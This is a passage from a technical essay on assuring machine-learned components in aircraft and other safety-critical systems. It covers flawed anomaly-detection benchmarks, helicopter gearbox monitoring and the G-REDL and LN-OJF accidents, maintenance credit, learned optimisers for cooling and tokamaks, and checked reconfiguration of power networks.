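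Some faults also go undetected because they barely show in the sensor data. Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, estimated the health of the parts of a simulated jet engine from 13 sensors, averaged over each cruise. They tried all 286 combinations of three sensors, and none could reliably identify wear in the fan or the low-pressure compressor. They suspect that the engine's controller hides the symptoms by holding the fan speed steady. When they tested the model on engines whose only fault was in the fan, its predictions of remaining life were typically off by about 20 flights, compared with 10 to 13 for nearly all the other fault types. It overestimated the remaining life, which is the dangerous direction. More training on the same averages would probably not help much, but measurements at take-off power might.

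### Why benchmark scores misled

Published scores for anomaly detectors rose quickly for years, but Wu and Keogh (2020) argue in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* that much of this progress may be an illusion. They examined popular test sets from Yahoo, NASA and others, and found that most of the individual examples had at least one of four flaws. Some anomalies could be found with a single line of code. Some recordings contained far too many anomalies, some had wrong labels, and in some the anomaly tended to come at the end, so a detector could score well by always flagging the last readings.

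Later work found the same problems. The survey *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) describes one dataset in which a single long anomaly accounts for about 65% of all the anomalous readings. A detector that finds only this anomaly appears to catch most of what is there. An anomaly near the end of a recording can still be realistic, according to the survey, since machines usually run normally and then fail.

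The scoring was flawed too. Under a convention called point adjustment, a detector that flags any one reading in an anomaly gets credit for every reading in it. Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could then rival published methods. It is easy to see how. Suppose that anomalies last 100 readings and make up 10% of the data, and that a program raises alarms at random on 5% of readings. It hits at least one reading in an anomaly with probability

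$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

Point adjustment therefore counts 99.4% of the anomalous readings as detected and about 69% of the flagged readings as correct. F1, the usual score for combining these two measures, runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.81 with the adjustment but 0.07 without it.

Researchers have started to fix this. *PaAno* (2026), which presents a detector based on short patches of a signal, drops point adjustment and uses measures that don't depend on a chosen threshold. It uses TSB-AD, a collection with corrected labels published in 2024 by Liu and Paparrizos. Liu and Paparrizos compared 40 methods on it, including general-purpose models pretrained on many kinds of time series, and found that simple statistical methods often matched or beat the neural networks. General-purpose models have improved since then, but even a much better score on mixed public data would not give the false-alarm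 rate for a particular type of generator in a particular type of aircraft.

Data from the intended application are more informative. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024) uses real telemetry, with labels and scoring designed around what spacecraft operators need. The team collected data from three missions and used two in the benchmark. The typical algorithms it tried did not meet those needs, and the team concluded that new approaches were necessary.

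Recent laboratory results look better, but they don't show how often a detector would be wrong in normal flight. The 2026 detector for a Boeing 787-style electrical network misclassified about 3% of its simulated test records. At one decision a second, the same rate would mean about 110 errors an hour. The rate in flight could be much lower, because quiet cruising flight is easier to classify than a test set full of faults, but measuring it would require long recordings of normal flight.

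### A British trial on helicopter gearboxes

Helicopters provide the longest practical record. The gearbox that drives a helicopter's main rotor has no backup, so if it breaks up, the aircraft usually crashes. In the early 1990s, North Sea operators began to fit health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS), which measure vibration and compute indicators for each gear and shaft. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) believes these systems contributed significantly to a fall in accidents.

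They also missed faults. In 2002 engineers removed a Super Puma's gearbox after its chip detector, a magnet that collects metal particles from the oil, gave a warning. They found a large crack in a gear called the bevel pinion. A crack of this kind doesn't normally shed metal, and the warning came only because a second crack happened to release a fragment. Several vibration indicators had been drifting, but none far enough to trigger an alert.

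The case led the CAA to commission a learned detector from GE Aviation, which Bristow Helicopters tried on its fleet of Super Pumas. CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes the method. For each component, the developers fitted a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to past indicator values $x$:

$$p(x) = \sum_k w_k\, N(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Cluster $k$ has centre $\mu_k$, spread $\Sigma_k$ and weight $w_k$. A low $p(x)$ means the combination of values is unusual, even if each value is normal by itself. One set of models used the values and another used their changes over time. An alert required three of the last four measurements to be beyond the threshold.

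Years of undetected sensor faults had contaminated the training data. A model that learns from such data may treat a broken sensor as normal. The developers therefore removed the clusters that seemed least typical of the fleet as a whole. They discarded the influence of 8% of the data, instead of their usual 1% or 2%.

Applied to the old recordings, the detector flagged the cracked pinion about 40 hours before the gearbox was removed. This result is encouraging, but it covers one fault, examined in retrospect, that the developers knew about from the start. Two in-service trials followed, in 2006 and 2008.

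| Trial and system | Alerts | Fleet flying hours per alert |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, existing system | 1,381 | 7.2 |
| 2006, learned detector | 1,484 | 6.7 |
| 2008, existing system | 1,749 | 6.3 |
| 2008, learned detector, threshold 0.90 | 1,509 | 7.4 |
| 2008, learned detector, threshold 0.98 | 587 | 18.9 |

The thresholds in the last two rows are on a scale from 0 (normal) to 1 (clearly anomalous). GE Aviation calculated the last row afterwards and found that a stricter setting would have cut the alerts by more than 60%. It would still have triggered an alert in 14 of the 15 example cases that the developers described from 2007 and 2008. Those 15 cases included one false or premature alert and four that nobody could explain, so 14 out of 15 (93%) is not a detection rate.

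Many of the other finds were faults in the monitoring equipment. In the first trial, the developers described six cases that only the learned detector had caught, and five were such faults. These finds are valuable, since a broken sensor can't warn of anything, but they are weak evidence that the detector finds cracks. The detector also raised no alert for bearing damage in a tail rotor that the existing system had detected. The developers then added a model that used only the shaft indicators, and it flagged the damage clearly.

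The trial's main weakness is that nobody learned what was wrong with the rejected gearboxes. Bristow requested reports from the helicopter's manufacturer, Eurocopter, and received none. The first trial therefore counted an alert as correct if the operator decided maintenance was necessary and the readings returned to normal afterwards. A new gearbox may well give normal readings whether or not the old one was faulty. The CAA nevertheless regarded the detector as clearly effective and expected such systems to raise gearbox monitoring to a satisfactory level.

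### What monitoring missed

On 1 April 2009, a Super Puma helicopter registered G-REDL was flying oil workers to Aberdeen when its gearbox broke up and the main rotor came off. All 16 people on board died, according to the AAIB's *Initial Report 2 G-REDL* (2009). The cause was a fatigue crack in a planet gear, one of eight small gears that roll around the inside of a larger ring.

AAIB's *Report on the Accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma, G-REDL* (2011) records that the monitoring system logged 667 chip warnings on 24 March. No one investigated them because the ground computer displayed no alert, which could happen if someone had not closed the data card correctly. The next day engineers found a metal particle on the chip detector, but after a misunderstanding with the manufacturer they did not open that part of the gearbox. The gearbox failed 36 flying hours later.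 The vibration data had shown no unusual trend in the planet gears.

Seven years later, on 29 April 2016, another helicopter, an EC225 registered LN-OJF, lost its rotor near Bergen, and all 13 people on board died. AIBN's *Report on the air accident near Turøy* (2018) found a fatigue fracture in the same kind of planet gear. This time no monitoring system gave any warning, and investigators found no fault in the chip detection system or in the crew's checks.

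The cracks in this gear grew beneath the surface and released little metal. The designers had assumed that a damaged bearing surface would flake and shed metal well before the gear broke. The chip detection system caught only 12% of the particles from that part of the gearbox. If it caught each particle independently, the gear would have had to shed 24 particles for the system to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

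The Accident Investigation Board Norway also concluded that the vibration monitoring could not detect fatigue fractures in these planet gears. The Board found no rising trend or abnormal behaviour in the recordings. A learned detector using the same indicators would probably have raised no alarm either. It might have done better with other sensors or the raw vibration signal, but someone would have to demonstrate that on cracked gears.

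The two accidents call for different remedies. The system had recorded a symptom before the first accident, and the failure was in how that information was handled afterwards. There was almost nothing to detect before the second, so only a change to the gear, its permitted life or its sensors would have helped. Regulators later required the removal of planet gears with one supplier's bearings and shortened the permitted life of the rest.

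### Evidence for maintenance credit

Most monitoring systems supplement the normal inspections, so a missed fault leaves an aircraft no worse off than it would be without monitoring. This changes when an operator gets maintenance credit, which is permission to use a monitoring system's output in place of a required inspection or part replacement. The operator then relies on the absence of an alarm as evidence that the part has no fault.

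The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (AC 43-218, 2022) starts from the monitored system and how serious its failure would be. If the monitoring fulfils a mandatory requirement, such as an airworthiness directive, the FAA treats the function as critical by default. The data link and ground computers should have the same integrity as the rest of the chain. Operators must plan for missing data, if necessary by sending a technician to do the old manual task. The 667 unread warnings on G-REDL show why they need such a plan. The FAA also does not allow monitoring to replace Required Inspection Items, which are especially important checks.

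Older FAA guidance for helicopters, AC 29-2C MG 15, prefers direct evidence that a detector works, such as tests on parts with deliberate damage or faults found in service. It also provides for a controlled introduction in which the old inspections continue alongside the new method. This is the right approach, but collecting enough faults is difficult. To claim with 95% confidence that a detector catches 99% of faults, a manufacturer needs about 300 independent faults and no misses. Between 2001 and 2016, operators of the two helicopter types in these accidents found 29 cases of flaking in the planet-gear bearings. If a detector had caught all 29, its manufacturer could claim with the same confidence a detection rate of only about 90%, and only for flaking.

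Damaged parts are also useless as evidence if nobody examines them. Rajamani, in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, calls teardown data the most direct way to check whether a monitoring system was right. Airbus Helicopters did not cut open any of the planet gears that overhaul shops scrapped before the LN-OJF accident, so it remains uncertain whether others had hidden cracks. A manufacturer that wants credit for a learned detector should probably pay for such examinations from the start of the trial, and include parts that the detector classified as healthy, because examining only flagged parts would reveal false alarms but not missed faults.

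Industry standards now describe how to get airworthiness credit for health management systems. SAE's *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (ARP7122, 2025) covers the whole chain from sensor to maintenance decision, provides a checklist, and bases the required integrity on what a failure could do to the aircraft. Its counterpart for engines, SAE's *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*, states that it does not specify how much evidence is enough, so the applicant and the regulator have to agree on that.

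Accounts differ on how often regulators grant credit. SAE reports that several engine and aircraft makers have obtained approval, for example to extend inspection intervals. *Regulatory Aspects For Health Management In Aviation*, a presentation from the German Aerospace Center, states that regulators still do not recognise certified credit and offer little flexibility. Both may be accurate if regulators approve individual engine functions without recognising credit in general. According to Henry and colleagues, the airlines' standard maintenance-planning method limits credit to tasks that don't affect safety. A learned detector could receive such credit today, for instance by replacing a routine check on a galley chiller. Replacing the inspection of a rotor gearbox would require far more evidence than any published trial has produced.

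### When the detector causes the accident

A detector can also do harm when the equipment it protects is working. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising off Western Australia when it suddenly pitched nose-down twice, a few minutes apart. People and loose objects hit the ceiling, and at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the dives to false data from one of three units that measure the aircraft's motion and the air around it. The unit's data contained brief spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight control computers had a conventional filter for such spikes. When one unit's value differed too much from the middle value of the three, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then went back to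 current data, so a second spike that arrived at exactly that moment passed through. The computers responded as if the aircraft were close to stalling and pushed the nose down.

The filter had worked well in more than 28 million flight hours, and the investigators knew of no other dive with this cause. No ordinary test campaign would have found the problem by chance. The investigators concluded that the manufacturer's safety assessment had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes. The filter's rule was short and written down, so someone who asked how it would respond to two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could have worked out the answer in an afternoon. Engineers could ask the same question about a learned filter, but they would need testing or formal verification to answer it.

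A hazard analysis of a detector therefore has to cover its timing and surrounding logic as well as its error rates. The airliner's alarm, for example, requires three suspicious decisions in a row. A loose connector that produces a spike at every decision sets off the alarm, and if the alarm triggers automatic switching, the aircraft loses a healthy generator. A contact that arcs for two seconds out of every three never sets it off, even if the detector recognises the arcing every time, because each normal reading resets the count.

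## When can a learned optimiser choose the operating point?

A learned optimiser can choose the operating point if conventional software can check each choice against every limit that matters before it takes effect. Such checks are often possible for generator loads. They are much harder when a limit applies to something that can only be predicted, such as the temperature 15 minutes ahead, or when damage builds up even while the system stays within its limits.

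### Why the cheapest point tends to be risky

The most efficient setting of a system often lies on one of its limits, because stopping short of the limit leaves efficient capacity unused. Suppose a smaller version of the airliner has generators rated at 90 kVA. (A kilovolt-ampere is voltage times current, and all numbers for this aircraft are illustrative.) Its left engine is newer and burns less fuel per unit of power, so the load manager saves fuel by moving demand to the left generator. A fixed rule would load that generator to at most 75 kVA, while an optimiser that left no margin for prediction error would load it to 90 kVA. If the load turns out 6 kVA higher than predicted, the fixed rule still leaves 9 kVA to spare, but the optimiser's plan overloads the generator.

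An optimiser also tends to pick settings where its model is wrong in the favourable direction. Suppose that 100 combinations of loads would each slightly overload the generator, and the learned model wrongly passes each one as safe with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. Someone who picked one of them at random would have a 1% chance of being misled. The optimiser examines them all, and because they save the most fuel, it chooses any that the model passes. The probability that there is at least one is

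$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Errors in real models are correlated, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, the error rate on a test set can greatly understate the error rate at the settings an optimiser selects. This selection also breaks the guarantee of conformal prediction, because the selected settings are not exchangeable with the calibration data.

### Penalties, projection and error bounds

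Engineers write the problem as

$$\min_u f(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(u) \le 0$$

where $u$ is the setting, $f(u)$ is its cost and $g(u)$ is the amount by which it exceeds a limit. For the generator, $u$ lists the loads it supplies, $f(u)$ is the fuel burned and $g(u)$ is the total load minus 90 kVA. A real system has many such limits, and a setting must satisfy all of them at once.

A penalty turns the limit into a cost, so that the optimiser minimises

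$$f(u) + \lambda \max(0,\, g(u))^2$$

A penalty of $\lambda$ times the square of the overload is easy to use in training, but it discourages violations without forbidding them. If each extra kVA saves one unit of cost and $\lambda = 0.1$, the best plan overloads the generator by 5 kVA. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 reduces the overload to 0.5 kVA, but no finite value removes it. Steeper penalties can remove it in theory, but training applies them only to the training examples.

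Projection replaces a proposed setting with the nearest permitted one, much as a safety filter corrects a command. It guarantees that the setting meets the limit if the software calculates $g(u)$ correctly. If $g(u)$ depends on a prediction, projection guarantees only that the predicted value stays within the limit. It can still work much better than penalties. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a data-centre cooling system in which developers trained a network by imitation, then corrected its actions before use. This produced far fewer temperature violations than penalties did and still saved substantial power.

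A verified error bound deals with the prediction itself. Let $\hat{g}(u)$ be the predicted value, and suppose someone has proved that it is never too low by more than $e$. Then any setting with

$$\hat{g}(u) + e \le 0$$

is within the true limit. If the load prediction can be wrong by 5 kVA, the optimiser may plan for at most 85 kVA. A looser bound is just as safe, but it leaves less to gain over the fixed rule.

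| Bound on the prediction error | Highest planned load | Gain over the fixed rule | Share of the largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kVA | 90 kVA | 15 kVA | 100% |
| 2 kVA | 88 kVA | 13 kVA | 87% |
| 5 kVA | 85 kVA | 10 kVA | 67% |
| 10 kVA | 80 kVA | 5 kVA | 33% |
| 15 kVA | 75 kVA | None | None |

### How large are proven errors?

Research on power grids shows how large such bounds can be. Grid operators solve the optimal power flow problem to find the cheapest combination of generator outputs that meets demand without overloading any part of the grid. Conventional solvers are slow when operators must check thousands of combinations of demand and weather, so researchers train neural networks to predict the solution.

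In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated the exact worst case for such networks by mathematically searching the whole range of demand for the largest violation. They used a simplified, linear version of the problem on seven test grids with up to 300 buses (connection points), and let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The networks' average error was below 1%. The table gives the results for a grid with 118 buses and a maximum demand of 4,242 MW.

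| Limit exceeded | Average on test examples | Worst in 100,000 examples | Proven worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator output | 8 MW | 149 MW | 998 MW |
| Line flow | 1.4 MW | 16 MW | 511 MW |

Across the grids, the proven worst case was on average 6.7 times the worst in the data. If the 5 kVA for the aircraft generator were only the largest error seen in tests, and the true worst case were larger by the same factor, the bound would be 33.5 kVA. The optimiser could then plan for only 56.5 kVA, so the fixed rule would be better.

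For a grid with 57 buses, Venzke and colleagues proved that no demand in the range would make the neural network overload a line. The worst cases lay at the edges of the range, and on three of the grids, cutting 8 percentage points from each end reduced every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size. Developers can therefore train a network on a wider range than its operational design domain and verify it only inside the domain. This is easy when a simulator generates the data, but harder when the data must come from systems in service.

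In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the full nonlinear problem, for grids of up to 793 buses. They compared training that uses ordinary penalties with training that also penalises a proven bound on the worst violation. On the largest grid, the added penalty lowered the bound on voltage violations from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times. The first figure is physically absurd and probably comes mostly from looseness in the proof. On test examples, the largest violation rose from 0.01 to 0.05. The added penalty clearly made the network easier to verify, but it is less clear how much safer the network became. Giraud and colleagues accept that even 0.35 may be too large for wide use.

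They also point out that software can clamp a generator's planned output to its limits, but not voltages or line flows, which depend on the state of the whole grid. Clamping one generator also means another must make up the difference. In about half of Venzke and colleagues' networks, the worst generator violation was at the unit that balances supply and demand, which absorbs the errors in all the others.

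Checking each answer is often easier than proving something about the neural network. One of the designs Giraud and colleagues tested predicts only the generator settings, and a conventional calculation then works out every voltage and line flow. This is 40 to 140 times faster than full optimisation, compared with 6,780 to 60,397 times for the design that predicts everything. Losing most of the speedup seems worthwhile, because an operator can use the calculated values to reject any plan that breaks a limit.

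The cost of a plan can be checked in a similar way. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) notes that learned plans can be less than 1% too expensive on average but orders of magnitude worse in the worst case. It argues that rejecting networks for that reason is too pessimistic, and proposes plans that come with their own certificate. A second calculation can use duality, a standard result in optimisation, to find a cost that no permitted plan can go below. If that cost is 100 and the learned plan costs 101, the plan is at most 1% too expensive, whatever the network might do in other situations.

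### Cooling, and limits that nobody had written down

Google has used learned optimisation on working equipment for years. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that directly controlled the cooling of several data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted the effects of possible actions, and the system chose the one that would use the least energy within its safety constraints. It discarded actions to which it assigned low confidence. The local control system then checked each choice against its own constraints, and conventional rules took over if the optimiser broke one. Operators could take control at any time. Google also restricted the optimiser to a narrow operating range, which reduced the energy savings.

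Efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. An earlier Google claim of a 40% reduction drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence from a later experiment at two commercial facilities. Each facility alternated daily between a learned optimiser and the conventional controller for three months. In hours with similar weather and load, the optimiser used 9% less energy at one facility and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly describes this as two live experiments, not a broad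 and lasting deployment.

The optimiser had to respect 59 limits on its settings, which software could enforce, and 24 on later measurements, which it could only predict. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to choose penalties for the predicted limits and impossible to guarantee them. Instead, they trained ten networks and required

$$\mu + \sigma \le \text{limit}$$

where $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction and $\sigma$ is the spread between them. The margin grows where the networks disagree, which is sensible, but it isn't a verified bound, because networks trained on the same data can all be wrong together.

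Listing the limits was also difficult. The facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation broke a rule, but they had never needed to write down every rule in advance. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, and the conventional controller then took over.

Ordinary accuracy tests missed a serious fault in the early models. The old controller had rarely varied many of its settings, so a network could predict energy use well from the other measurements without using those settings, and would then be useless for choosing them. The team wrote tests to check whether the predictions changed correctly when a single setting changed, and sometimes accepted a higher average error to pass them.

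One of the savings came from two temperature sensors that disagreed. The water supply had a limit of 45°F at its main sensor, but the chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher. The optimiser learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction, which it is if the main sensor is accurate. If the main sensor reads 2°F too low, the optimiser has exploited a faulty measurement, and the water is over the limit at 47°F although the recorded temperature would be 45°F. Setting the chiller to 45°F would have kept the water within the limit in either case.

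Other savings did not depend on using up margin. For example, the optimiser ran the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could use less power. It saved the most in cool weather and at low load, when the equipment was furthest from its capacity.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites Zhan and colleagues, who in 2025 reported savings of 14% to 21% in a production data centre. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, sets out a cautious route into service: simulation with guardrails, a small physical testbed, "shadow mode", and then phased introduction. In shadow mode, the optimiser makes choices that nobody carries out. This can expose unsafe choices without risk, but it can't show how they would have affected the equipment.

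An aircraft manufacturer could adopt most of these safeguards, but not the whole method. The optimiser in the commercial buildings tried an uncertain but promising action 5% of the time, and its developers retrained it daily. Under EASA's current guidance, an approved model must stay frozen.

### Fusion plasma, and a limit that moves

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an electrically charged gas, for nuclear fusion. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a network in simulation to control all 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a Swiss tokamak, 10,000 times a second. In one test on the real machine, the plasma's boundary was typically within 0.75 cm of its target position. The researchers had aimed for 2 cm or less.

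The researchers knew that their simulator was inaccurate in some regions. They ended simulated runs that entered those regions and penalised the network, so it learned to avoid them. This is a good defence against the network exploiting simulator errors, but only those the developers know about.

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* that learned controllers still had significant drawbacks compared with conventional ones, and report improvements in accuracy and training time. Learned control has since spread to other machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that controllers on the American tokamak DIII-D reached their targets from the first run without further tuning. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network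 emulators* (2026) describes an experimental demonstration on Britain's MAST Upgrade.

These controllers follow a target. A different experiment on DIII-D comes closer to choosing an operating point. High pressure makes fusion more efficient, but too much can cause a tearing instability, which may end the run and damage the machine. The limit shifts as the plasma changes. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller with the reward

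$$R = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } T < k \\ k - T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ is the plasma pressure, $T$ is the predicted likelihood of an instability, both 25 milliseconds ahead, and $k$ is a threshold. With $k = 0.5$, the plasma stayed stable to the planned end of the high-performance phase, and the estimated likelihood stayed just below the threshold, as one would expect of an optimiser.

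Only the controller with $k = 0.2$ failed, although it should have been the safest. The model predicted an instability 300 milliseconds before the plasma was lost, and the controller called for less heating. But the heating was already at a minimum that the operators had set separately to keep the plasma in its high-performance state, and training had not included this minimum. Seo and colleagues compare only one run at each threshold, so the results give little evidence about which threshold is best, but they show that a sensible extra limit can prevent an optimiser from taking the action it needs to take.

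### Is separate protection enough?

A common argument is that an optimiser needs little assurance of its own if separate protection enforces the limits. Winther and Fredriksen's preferred design, a learned controller with an independent shutdown behind it, relies on this argument. The argument is sound when the list of limits is complete and the protection directly measures each quantity being limited. For example, an overload relay on the 90 kVA generator measures the actual current, so it works even if the load manager's prediction was badly wrong.

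Slow damage is easy to overlook. A common rule of thumb is that the insulation on a generator's windings lasts half as long for every 10°C increase in temperature. Suppose the windings run at 110°C under the fixed rule and 130°C under the optimiser, and the protection acts at 140°C. Under the optimiser, the insulation wears out four times as fast without triggering the protection. Luo and colleagues faced a milder problem with slow effects. A chiller could not start or stop more than once in two hours, but their model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so they used fixed rules to decide how many chillers to run. They also excluded theَ order of running the chillers from the experiment, because running time had to be balanced over several weeks.

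Limits can also conflict, as they did in the tokamak. On the aircraft, one rule might require the wing heaters to be on in icing conditions, while another caps the generator's load. If the optimiser has already used up the generator's capacity on loads that take time to shed, it may be unable to satisfy both rules when ice appears.

Finally, an optimiser that works near a limit may call on the protection more often. Suppose that the relay fails to act once in 1,000 overloads. If the fixed rule leads to an overload once in 100,000 flight hours, an unprotected overload has a probability of

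$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-8}$$

per flight hour. If the optimiser causes an overload every 1,000 hours, the figure is $10^{-6}$, or 100 times higher, although the relay is as good as before. Even successful trips have a cost, because each one cuts off loads or a generator.

The manufacturer therefore needs to limit how often the optimiser may trigger the protection. If an unprotected overload would be hazardous, the limit of $10^{-7}$ per flight hour allows one overload in 10,000 hours. That rate is low enough to constrain the optimiser but still practical to test. The test rigs would have to reproduce the loads and sensor errors of real flights, and the optimiser would have to run as close to the operating limit as it will in service.

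## When can a learned component reconfigure the system?

A learned component can reconfigure a system if engineers or conventional software have checked every configuration it can choose and every state the system passes through while changing configuration. This is feasible for a short list of configurations but much harder for a component that changes control laws in flight. The best-documented tests of such a component relied on a pilot and a conventional controller to take over.

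Reconfiguration is harder to assure than anomaly detection or optimisation because it starts after something has broken. An airliner with two working generators can survive a learned component wrongly disconnecting one, but if the left generator has already failed and the component disconnects the right one, only the batteries remain. Data are also scarcest for these failure states. Operators record thousands of hours of normal flight but almost none with a dead generator and a stuck contactor, so developers train the component on simulations that they can seldom check against reality.

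### How many configurations?

Suppose that the airliner's network has 12 contactors, each open or closed. (The numbers for the airliner are again illustrative.) That gives $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ configurations and

$$4{,}096 \times 4{,}095 = 16{,}773{,}120$$

ordered transitions from one to another. Faults add many more. A healthy contactor has four combinations of starting and final position, and a stuck one adds two, stuck open and stuck closed. With six possibilities for each contactor, and leaving out the cases where nothing moves, there are

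$$6^{12} - 4^{12} \approx 2.16 \text{ billion}$$

transitions. A computer that checks a million per second could test them all against a simple rule, such as never connecting two generators, in 36 minutes. But if it needed one second to simulate the voltages and currents in each transition, it would take 68 years, even with only one set of loads. The order of the movements matters too. A change that moves six contactors one at a time can happen in 720 orders, each with five intermediate configurations.

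Power grids can be reconfigured in far more ways. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a substation with $N$ connected elements can have up to $2^N$ switching actions, so a single substation with 12 elements can have as many options as the whole airliner.

### Getting safely from one state to another

A system can pass through unsafe states during reconfiguration even when its initial and final states are safe. *Network Topology Reconfiguration* (Morsy, Stiasny and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a five-bus test grid, where reaching a cheaper operating point requires changing both the division of output among the generators and a switch setting at a substation. If the operator changes the generators first, one line carries 112% of its rated load, and if the operator changes the switch first, a different line carries 105%.

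To change topology safely, the operator moves the generators to an intermediate setting that is safe under both the old and new topologies, switches topology, and then moves the generators to their final setting. Such an intermediate setting doesn't always exist. The operator may then have to use a third topology along the way, and some target configurations may be unreachable.

Morsy and colleagues automate the search for a safe switching sequence. A planner proposes a sequence using simplified equations, and a second program checks every step with the full power-flow equations and rejects sequences that fail. The method found sequences that passed this check on grids of up to 1,354 buses and cut operating costs by up to 18.4%. The check would work equally well with a learned planner, because it doesn't depend on how the sequence was produced. But it covers only the steady state after each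 step, so it can't rule out a dangerous surge during switching.

A partial reconfiguration can leave an aircraft less stable than its control system can handle. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes an aircraft lost this way in 1984, after its wings changed sweep without the matching transfer of fuel.

Switching between control laws adds another danger, because two controllers that are each stable can be unstable in alternation. Let $(p, q)$ be the errors in two controlled quantities. At each step, controller A turns them into $(2q, 0)$ and controller B turns them into $(0, 2p)$. Either controller alone removes any error within two steps. Alternating between them, starting with A, gives

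$$(0,1) \to (2,0) \to (0,4) \to (8,0) \to (0,16)$$

and the error doubles every time. One remedy is a minimum dwell time, here two steps, before the next switch. Another is to prove that a single measure of error shrinks under both controllers, which makes any order of switching safe, but many pairs of controllers have no such measure. A dwell time is easier to arrange, although it delays the response if the first switch was a mistake.

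### From a fixed table to free adaptation

Designers can give a learned component one of four degrees of authority. It can choose from a list of configurations that engineers have verified, propose any configuration to a conventional checker, adjust control laws within fixed limits, or adapt them freely in service. The table sets out what engineers must show for each.

| Authority | Stability during the change | Time to act | Way back |
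|---|---|---|---|
| Choose from a verified table | Engineers check every permitted change in advance | Enough for one lookup | The previous configuration, if its equipment still works |
| Propose to a checker | The checker examines every step | Enough for the proposal, the check and a possible refusal | A fallback that is ready when the checker refuses |
| Adjust control laws within limits | Analysis and tests cover every adjustment within the limits | Learning must keep up with the failure | A conventional law that can control the damaged system |
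| Adapt freely | The learning process itself must stay stable | Learning must keep up with the failure | A saved earlier version, which may not suit the damage |

Before acting on an entry in a verified table of configurations, conventional code should confirm that the entry's conditions hold. For example, "Run everything from the right generator" is safe only if the right generator works. With this check in place, a learned component that only ranks the entries can still make a poor choice, but not one that the engineers have ruled out.

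The airliner has 100 milliseconds to restore power to its essential busbar. Suppose detection takes 20 milliseconds, and opening one contactor, confirming that it is open and closing another takes 40. That leaves 40 milliseconds to choose a new configuration. If proposing a configuration and checking it takes 25, there is no time for a second proposal if the checker refuses the first. The manufacturer would do better to use a table here and keep the checker for slower decisions, such as how to rearrange the network for the rest of the flight.

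Adjusting control laws is a different kind of reconfiguration, because there may be no list of configurations to check. IEC 61508's advice against dynamic reconfiguration is most relevant here.

### Learned switching on power grids

Most of the recent research on learned reconfiguration concerns power grids, where switching can relieve an overloaded line without paying power stations to change their output. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a learned policy with a checker in simulation. The checker simulates the next step of each proposed action and, if any line would exceed its limit, substitutes the closest action that passes. The table gives averages over 30 runs of at most 200 steps each, on a small grid in normal conditions.

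| Controller | Steps before the run ended | Highest line load |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 164.3 | 92% |
| Learned policy with checker | 187.6 | 89% |
| Random actions with checker | 102.1 | 96% |

Malik describes safety as guaranteed at run time whatever the quality of the policy. The last row doesn't support that, because the checker also screened the random actions and those runs still ended about halfway through on average. Like any run-time guard, the checker has to identify which states are recoverable, and it can't do that by looking only one step ahead.

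After a forced line outage, the learned policy alone failed within about 50 steps on average. Adding the checker helped, but the checker often had to override the policy. A two-level design, in which the policy sets broader goals and the checker screens the resulting actions, ran to the end of every stress test. Twenty such runs without a collapse show, with 95% confidence, only that the collapse rate is below about 14%. The checker also predicted the grid's behaviour with the same software that simulated the grid, an advantage it would not have on a real grid.

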